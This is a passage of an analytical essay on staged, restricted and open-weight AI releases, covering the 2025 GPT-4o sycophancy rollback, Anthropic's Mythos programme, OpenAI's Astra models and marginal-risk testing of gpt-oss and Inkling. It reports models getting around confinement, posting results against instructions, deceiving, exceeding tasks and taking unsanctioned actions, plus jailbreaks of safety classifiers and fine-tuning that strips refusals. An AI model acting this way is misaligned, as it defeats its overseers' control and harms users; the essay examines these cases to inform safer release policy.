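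But drug trials are also a form of staged release, since they proceed in phases and researchers keep studying a drug after it reaches the market. A trial differs from what Facebook did because the researchers decide in advance what to measure, the participants know they are taking part, and a bad result can keep the drug from everyone else. Mizrahi's comparison is therefore a good argument only against stages that lack these features.

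### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's ability to catch problems was tested when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

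By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

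The fault came from training. OpenAI had the model write answers, scored them in several ways, and adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

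Several checks should have caught this before the launch:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour gave good results, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests that could block a launch looked mostly at what a malicious user might do with the model, and flattery harms ordinary users.
- Staff who tried out the model reported that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style.
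- In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of its testers' impressions. It launched it because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with real users was the kind of small first stage that advocates of iteration recommend, but its results were misleading. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped make the model flattering. A test like this can't detect the fault, because a more flattering model scores better. Facebook made a comparable mistake when it took users' attention as a sign that they were well served. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over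 time.

Even so, the episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI published a candid account of its mistakes within a week of withdrawing the update. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user ratings looked good. It also said it would announce small updates, as it had not done with this one, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Facebook took far longer to correct most of the faults Zuckerberg apologised for.

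### When learning from use works

OpenAI could correct the update quickly partly because the change was abrupt. Users could compare ChatGPT with the version from two days earlier, and they complained. A model that became slightly more flattering every month might never have provoked those complaints. Emotional dependence, which features in some of the lawsuits over chatbots, can take months to develop, and a company that counts visits may mistake it for satisfaction and so learn nothing from it.

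Harm to people who do not use the product is even harder to notice. Someone who believes a fake news story has no button for reporting it to the developer whose model generated it. Rohingya families could suffer from posts they never saw. To address such harms, a developer would need reports from outsiders, such as journalists or local organisations, and staff who could act on them.

The harm must also develop more slowly than the developer can respond. Bad advice spread over a weekend is serious, but the developer has time to correct most of it. An attack on a power grid could be over before anyone has read the logs, so a developer cannot wait for an attack before learning how to prevent one. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful abilities before the developer has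 dealt with them.

Finally, the developer must be able to reverse the step. Restoring the old GPT-4o took a day, whereas no one can recall published weights. thezvi concludes that a developer can be much bolder when it keeps control of the model. But withdrawing a product does not undo its earlier effects. For example, restoring the old GPT-4o would not return the job of someone who left it in April 2025 because ChatGPT had praised the idea.

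A case from 2026 met these conditions better. OpenAI let some of its staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods, and monitored what it did. The model sometimes got around restrictions meant to confine it, which earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can halt the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be minor. It restored limited access only after this. The users were few, the company could watch them, and it could switch the model off. Even so, the model posted one result on a public website against instructions, and other people had used it before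 OpenAI took it down.

### What a staged release has to specify

A developer that wants to learn from each stage has to decide beforehand what to measure, how long the stage will last and which results would prevent the next stage.

The measure should track the harm itself and not depend on whether users are pleased. For sycophancy, reviewers could read a sample of conversations, with users' permission, and count how often the model endorses a dangerous plan. Each version's results should be compared with those of both the previous version and the last one that outsiders examined thoroughly, so that a series of small increases does not go unnoticed.

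How long a stage should last depends on how rare the harm is and how slowly it builds up. Suppose a fault occurs independently in each conversation with probability p. The chance of seeing no cases in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. A developer therefore needs about 3/p conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, that is 30,000 conversations, and a trial with 5,000 would miss it about 61% of the time. Someone also has to recognise the fault when it appears. If a harm takes six months to develop in one person, more conversations don't help, because the developer has to follow the same people for six months.

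OpenAI has gone furthest in defining when an extreme capability should stop a release. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches "Critical". In August 2026, the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It expanded its tests, slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. With suitable tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Later that month, the company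 cancelled the release of one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

OpenAI is therefore willing to stop at least some releases, at a commercial cost. The framework still leaves much to judgement, because it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently" and OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that advises on safeguards. A stricter rule is feasible for everyday harms such as flattery. A developer could give an update to 1% of users for a month and cancel it if the model's rate of endorsing dangerous plans rose by more than a fixed amount, regardless of the update's ratings. Before releasing a model's weights, the developer would have to complete such stages on a hosted version and separately test what people could do with the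 model after fine-tuning.

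## The case for giving selected users access first

A developer can also give a small group access to a full-strength model before everyone else. People mostly defend this for abilities that help both attackers and defenders. For example, a model that finds software flaws could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, but it could also help the company that wrote the software find and fix those flaws.

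If a criminal and a software company get the model on the same day, the criminal has the advantage. The criminal needs only one exploitable flaw, but the company has to check every reported flaw, write and test fixes, and get customers such as hospitals to install them. If the company gets the model months earlier, it can repair many flaws before the criminal starts looking. The head start helps little if attackers can soon get an equally good model elsewhere.

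### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acted on this argument on 7 April 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced that it would give access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It would not release the model to the public. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called this a departure from earlier releases of leading commercial models.

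Anthropic's reason for giving selected users access first was that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and feared that some would be less careful. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the model made large-scale attacks more likely that year.

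The company offered partners up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It said it had to develop safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs before a wider release. It planned to try the safeguards on a weaker model, where a failure would do less damage.

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the original 50 or so partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic chose new partners whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic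 still ruled out a general release because it did not have good enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that did.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of this class to everyone under the name Claude Fable 5. The Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards on cybersecurity.

The main safeguard in Fable 5 is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse during a conversation. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead if a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a rival system. The user receives a notice when this happens. Anthropic reported that the switch occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had deliberately made the classifiers too strict, so they also caught harmless requests.

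The 5% figure is an average, and it mostly measures inconvenience. A novelist might never encounter the safeguards, while a biologist would get the older model for most professional questions. The figure also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests got through. There is better evidence on that question. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the classifiers for a reward, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short trial.

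According to Anthropic, only the safeguards had changed since April. Mythos 5 was at least roughly as capable as Mythos Preview, and the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. But on 2 June it wrote that sufficient safeguards did not exist, and on 9 June it wrote that its safeguards were "robust enough". Anthropic is unlikely to have built them in a week, so the work was probably almost finished by 2 June. Neither of the earlier announcements named a test the safeguards had to pass, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which result led Anthropic to release the model.

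Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the classifiers and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. When Anthropic checked Amazon's report, it found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. The marginal risk was therefore small, at least for this technique. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic could suspend and correct Fable 5 because it hosts the model.

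### Wider vetted access

Anthropic then widened access to the less restricted version. On 21 August it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that Mythos 5 was now available in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. Customers can benefit from the model this way, but they can't ask it for whatever they like. In October Anthropic opened a verification programme with three levels of access, so that security teams could apply for the level that suited their work.

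The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is still available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and life scientists apply through a separate programme. The public gets the same underlying model with safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2. Restricted access, which began as a stage before public release, has therefore become a permanent second tier.

### When the model itself is the problem

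OpenAI has a similar system. It gave vetted security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, and in September it offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations shortly before releasing it to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version refuses to write code that demonstrates an attack. The Next Web (2026) reported that vetted security teams would get a version designed to refuse fewer legitimate requests.

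OpenAI had a different reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back, as Ray reported. These are failures of alignment, meaning that the model does not behave as its developer intends, and they can harm even users who have no bad intentions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, which is when such faults matter most.

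Vetting users does not stop a model from deceiving them or taking unauthorised actions. Organisations that qualify for early access, such as power companies, often run the systems where such actions would do the most damage. To prevent this behaviour, the developer has to retrain the model or supervise it more closely.

OpenAI's AI agents had recently hacked into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and the company paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. OpenAI says it held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted one on 28 August. It also introduced alignment tests that could block a model even from internal use, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra.

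GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the same level as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released Astra models with that rating in September and November, and cancelled another in between because of its conduct. A measure of capability would not have explained these decisions.

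Anthropic's programme faces the same difficulty. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed little misaligned behaviour. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Mythos 5. These actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic still insisted that month that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

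### Criteria for restricted access

Anthropic's decisions suggest four criteria for restricting access and later widening it:

1. The model crosses a capability threshold, beyond which it gives attackers serious help they could not get from existing tools.
2. The first users protect many other people and can keep their own access secure.
3. The public version has safeguards that withstand determined attempts to evade them.
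4. Defenders have had time to repair what the model can find.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra adds a requirement that the model itself behave acceptably, whoever uses it.

Anthropic has done the most to make the third criterion precise. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. The ratings are based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires, and how easily others could discover it. The bypass that Amazon found would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak. A developer could also use it before launch, by promising to withhold a model while any known jailbreak scores above a fixed level.

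The fourth criterion is the least developed. Anthropic predicted in June that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That gives a rough deadline, but Anthropic set no target for repairs. Some evidence suggests that the head start was useful. Anthropic's product page *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla fixed an additional 271 flaws in its April release with help from Mythos Preview, more than 20 times its monthly average.

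But finding flaws is now faster than fixing them. CyberScoop reported that users of Claude Security had repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week. At that pace, the Glasswing partners would need over 14 weeks to repair the 10,000 serious flaws they had found by June, but Fable 5 came out nine weeks after the project began. CyberScoop also cites a joint report by three security organisations, which concluded that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term.

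Defenders may have kept their head start after Fable 5 launched, because the classifiers are supposed to keep the dangerous abilities from attackers. But finishing the remaining repairs before attackers get those abilities now depends on the classifiers working. A developer can release sooner if it trusts its safeguards, but if it doubts them, it should wait until defenders have repaired most of the serious flaws.

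### Unequal access

One objection is that restricted access favours organisations that are already powerful. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 had access or an invitation at the time, which was at most 0.1% of those in need. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A security firm without access might lose customers to a less skilled competitor that has it.

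Defenders of the policy can reply that when Apple or Mozilla fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Releasing the unrestricted model to all would also be a poor way to help a small hospital, which may have nobody to use it and would face criminals using it. This is a good reply for widely used software, but it doesn't help an organisation whose software was written only for its own use, and it doesn't address unfair competition between security firms.

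Anthropic has reduced the inequality somewhat. It charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview after the free credits and $10 for Mythos 5, and now charges from $8 for Mythos 5.2. Security teams can also apply without an invitation. The objection grows stronger the longer access stays restricted, since a few months' delay harms a rival firm much less than permanent exclusion.

### Private choice

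A related objection is that a company should not decide alone who gets protection. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot check whether it followed its own criteria. Withholding the names may be justified, because a public list would show criminals whose access was worth stealing. But Anthropic could publish how many applicants it accepts and rejects, by country and industry, without that risk.

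Anthropic anticipated part of this objection in April, when it suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be the best place for such projects. It also says it has consulted the US government on expanding access. Government involvement doesn't guarantee a fair choice, since a government may put its own country first. The export controls in June applied to foreign nationals, and the United States also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). An independent body with published rules and a right of appeal would answer the objection better than either a company or a single government.

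### Warnings as marketing

Critics may also suspect that a company calls its model dangerous to advertise it. Axios observed that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep hacking abilities away from criminals while earning money from them, at a time when both companies were considering selling shares to the public.

Anthropic's warning can be true even if the company could profit from it. Outsiders can check part of the warning, because the people who maintain OpenBSD and other software repaired the flaws it described. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that lets anyone confirm later that the company already had the details. This is good evidence that the model can find serious flaws, but weaker evidence that a public release in April would have led to large attacks, because that also depends on who would have used the model and how quickly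 defenders would have responded.

The suspicion fits the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra less well. OpenAI lost a product it had planned to launch in October, and it said the reason was that the model was deceptive, which is an unattractive quality in an assistant.

### How little of this rests on social media

In its announcements of 7 April, 2 June and 9 June, Anthropic gave as its reasons what the model did in tests, the damage that past cyberattacks caused, and the speed at which rivals were catching up. None of the announcements mentions social media. Jain's stated reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra came from the company's own tests of the model.

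The result still resembles what some critics of social media want, because Anthropic kept a model from the public until it had safeguards, as Harris and Raskin urged developers to do in 2023. But the argument for Project Glasswing does not depend on how much harm Facebook did in Myanmar.

The reasoning is also hard to apply to the harms people associate with social media platforms. A browser maker can fix a security flaw once and protect everyone who installs the update, but there is no similar fix for people's tendency to believe false rumours. Early access to a text generator might help researchers build detectors, as OpenAI hoped with GPT-2, or help local groups learn to recognise automated propaganda. Neither would remove people's susceptibility to propaganda, so a head start of a few months would give much less protection against disinformation than against hacking.

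## The case for open release and the tests proposed for it

Restricted access lets the developer decide who may use a model and for what. Some people think this kind of control was the real problem with social media. A few companies ran systems that shaped what billions of people read, and nobody else could inspect them, alter them or run a different version. Advocates of open release think keeping AI models on company computers would repeat this arrangement, so they want developers to publish the weights.

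### Open weights as a remedy for closed platforms

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that people increasingly get information through AI models, much as they do through social media platforms. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say to every user. If the weights are public, others can change what the model will say. For example, a drugs charity could retrain a model that refuses to discuss safe doses.

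Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the web browser as its precedent. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began as a response to one company's attempt to own the "front door to the web", and its technology chief sees the same thing happening in AI. The report describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal.

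Open weights also help outsiders study a model. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a review by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that researchers using closed models did little more than enter prompts and read the answers, while most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights. Companies also regularly retire hosted models, which makes earlier experiments impossible to repeat. Some social media platforms cut off researchers' access to their data, but a developer can't do that with a model researchers have already downloaded.

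Releasing a model's weights is a good but partial answer to the complaint that nobody could study the platforms. Critics of Facebook wanted to examine the software that chose posts and to know what it had shown to whom. Weights give outsiders something like the software, but no record of how people use the model. When people run it on private machines, no company has those records either. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

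Open weights do not end dependence on large companies either. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, so most people who adapt a model still rely on a company that can afford to build it. If that company changes its policy, they can still use the version they already have.

### The senators' letter about LLaMA

Meta, the company social media critics complain about most, was also an early supporter of open weights. In February 2023 it offered its language model LLaMA to researchers, and the weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator who could remove them.

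On 6 June the leaders of a US Senate subcommittee on technology, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Their letter, published in Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), warned of spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak* quotes them as saying that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" because the release had so few protections. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* reports that they also wrote that open models "will always be available to bad actors".

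Supporters of open-source AI saw the letter as a threat while Congress was considering new laws. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told Meta's staff that the company remained committed to open science. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 the next month.

The senators were right that nobody could take LLaMA back, but their letter made a weaker case about how much harm this would do. They wrote that it was "easy to imagine" spammers adopting the model, although spammers had operated without it for decades. Meta's defenders could not show that the model would make no difference. Both sides needed a way to estimate how much LLaMA added to the harm people could already do.

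### What a developer gives up

A developer that withholds its model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't undo publication. If it waits needlessly, people lose some months of benefits, whereas the danger from a mistaken release lasts as long as someone keeps a copy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls this a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" where a model has dangerous abilities.

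Trained refusals give little protection once a model's weights are published. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, explains that an attacker can undo them by fine-tuning the model on a small number of harmful examples. The attacker doesn't have to collect the examples, because the model will generate them on request. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but researchers have restored it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

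Once one skilled person or team has removed a model's refusals, they can upload the altered model for everyone else. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that were deliberately fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Anyone can find them by searching for "uncensored".

Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. Casper estimates that this makes models roughly ten times more resistant to tampering. Even so, current methods withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and a user can supply the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search engine.

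Hosted models have similar weaknesses, and some developers sell fine-tuning services that people can use to weaken a model's safeguards. But a host can fix a fault for every user, while a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it.

However, being unable to recall a released model matters only in proportion to the harm the model causes, so a developer has to estimate how much harm its model would add.

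### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues designed a procedure for estimating marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. They applied it to several kinds of misuse, including sexual images of real people made without their consent.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst says who would do what, and with what resources. Here, individuals or online groups use image generators to make sexual pictures of people they know or of public figures.
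2. **Describe the existing risk.** People had used Photoshop for this for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older software.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the pictures, and a non-profit coordinates removal across several platforms. The older software had already spread too widely for anyone to withdraw it.
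4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** People can fine-tune an open image model to depict one particular person, and others can then use it without any skill at editing photos. A hosted generator can block such requests. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents.
5. **Ask how easily defenders can respond.** Nobody can stop the general models from spreading, since many run on a phone or laptop. Websites can still remove versions that someone has tailored for this purpose.
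6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** For instance, better safeguards in future models would not stop people from misusing the old ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image models added considerable risk of this kind. They concluded the opposite about software that finds security flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could also use AI, and no criminals were known to have successfully used open-weight models for this purpose.

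That second judgement was reasonable in February 2024 but now looks much weaker. It depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Claude Mythos Preview put the latter assumption in doubt in April 2026, and Anthropic restricted access to the model largely to preserve defenders' better access. The sixth step proved useful here because it had recorded what to watch for.

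Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of the dangers of open models and found that six had skipped or only partly completed at least one step. Those six studies had therefore not shown an increase in risk, though there may still be one.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can't settle a release decision alone. It doesn't compare the risk with the benefits of release or account for the downsides of withholding a model, and it can't cover harms that nobody has thought of.

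### A worked example

Marginal risk is the expected yearly harm with the model minus the expected yearly harm without it. Expected yearly harm is the number of attempts in a year, times the share that succeed, times the harm from each success. The table illustrates this calculation with invented numbers.

| | Disinformation without the model | Disinformation with it | Severe attack without the model | Severe attack with it |
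|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10,000 | 50,000 | 10 | 12 |
| Share that succeed | 1% | 0.4% | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Harm from each success | $5,000 | $5,000 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected harm a year | $500,000 | $1 million | $10 million | $36 million |

In the disinformation case, an attempt is a false story, and it succeeds if it spreads and costs somebody money. The model lets people write five times as many stories, but readers have no more time to read them, so a smaller share succeeds. The marginal risk is $500,000 a year. A critic who blamed the model for every successful story written with it could estimate $1 million, and one who assumed that harm grows in proportion to output would expect an increase of $2 million.

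The severe attack might be the release of an engineered disease. Its marginal risk is $26 million a year, or 52 times as much, although very few people try and nearly all of them fail. Even with the model, the chance of a successful attack is 0.036% in any year and less than 0.4% over ten years. If a decade passed without an attack, the developer would therefore learn almost nothing about whether publishing had been safe.

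The second result is also much less certain. If the model did not improve the attackers' chances, the marginal risk would be $2 million, from the two extra attempts. If it raised their chances to 1 in 10,000, the marginal risk would be $110 million. No experiment can measure success rates this low, so a developer has to test whether the model helps with the difficult steps of an attack and then make a judgement.

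A model can also lower the figures if defenders use it, and the marginal risk may then be negative. The result depends heavily on what goes in the "without" columns. A developer choosing between publishing weights and offering a hosted service should include in those columns the harm from the hosted service, including misuse by people who get around its safeguards. If another developer has already published an equally capable model, the figures with and without the release will be almost the same. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* warns that evaluators often struggle to agree on such a baseline.

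### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, which is a poor measure of risk when anyone can remove the refusals. The OpenAI team instead made the model as dangerous as they could, a method Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

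The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. The team then trained it in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. The biology training taught it to search the web and included questions with specialist data. The hacking training used 264 puzzles from security competitions.

The biology training raised the model's scores substantially. The fine-tuned model did better than human experts on long written questions about biological threats but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with web search.

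The hacking training achieved very little. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every time unless the team gave it hints. Many of the failures came from problems such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, not from a lack of security knowledge.

OpenAI used the results to judge whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" level of danger, which for biology means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. The company's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach that level. OpenAI also used the results to judge whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and reported that existing open-weight models came close to the fine-tuned version on most tests.

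OpenAI deserves credit for asking both questions, because a model can be no more dangerous than its rivals and still be too dangerous to publish. The tests also leaned towards caution, since the team did not fine-tune the rival models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and most of the tests substituted harmless tasks for dangerous ones, all of which could have made gpt-oss look safer. OpenAI also judged the results itself, although it wanted to release the model.

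OpenAI cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half, but the model did as well on biology as a comparable model trained without the cut. This should worry developers who rely on filtering, although more thorough removal may work.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used a similar approach in 2026 for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test.

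Thinking Machines' own staff tested the models on weapons and hacking, on many other kinds of misuse, and on harmful requests in 17 languages, sent as text, images or sound. Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users such as children, FAR.AI for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for signs that the model would scheme or sabotage its tasks. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. These versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

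The company followed good practice by bringing in four outside testers and considering whether Inkling would be easier to use than its rivals, which test scores may not show. Its account is otherwise less informative than OpenAI's. It gives no scores, and the fine-tuning it describes made the models obedient, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at dangerous tasks. The company based its conclusion almost entirely on comparison with other models, arguing that people could already download models at least as strong and that defenders were already dealing with them.

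Thinking Machines admits that this reasoning will work less well as its models approach the frontier. It suggests moving towards open weights in stages, starting with hosted access for a few users, then a hosted fine-tuning service, then monitored access for the public. A hosted fine-tuning service lets customers adapt a model while the developer monitors what they do and keeps the weights. Thinking Machines sells one, called Tinker, so the suggestion suits its business, but such a service does offer many of the benefits of openness in a form that the developer can withdraw. The company has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or cause it to stop.

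### The rising baseline

Comparing a new model with those already public has a serious weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten developers publish models in turn, and each model raises the success rate of the severe attack by a fifth over the previous one. The first adds $7.2 million to the expected yearly harm of $36 million, and its developer may reasonably call that small. By the tenth release, the expected harm is about $223 million, more than six times the original. Every developer could truthfully say that its model was only slightly more dangerous than the last. OpenAI's step-by-step comparisons of GPT-2 had the same weakness, but with many developers, perhaps nobody is responsible for the total.

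The baseline is moving quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a level closed models first reached 93 days earlier. The gap in hacking ability may be wider. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). With that lag, open-weight models would match the April version of Claude Mythos between August and November 2026.

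Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of releases, each adding a little risk, could not gradually bring open models to a high or critical level. A developer can do this by setting a ceiling that does not move when rivals release new models, as OpenAI's "High" level was meant to do. It can also compare each new model with the open-weight models available on a fixed date, such as January 2025.

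The problem with a fixed ceiling is that if a rival has already published a model above it, a developer that withholds its own gives up the benefits and prevents little harm. Marginal risk is the right measure for a company that wants to know what difference its own decision will make, but not for a society deciding how much danger to accept, because a society can restrain all the developers together. No single country can do this, however. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and wants the United States to develop safer alternatives.

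### How many developers run such tests

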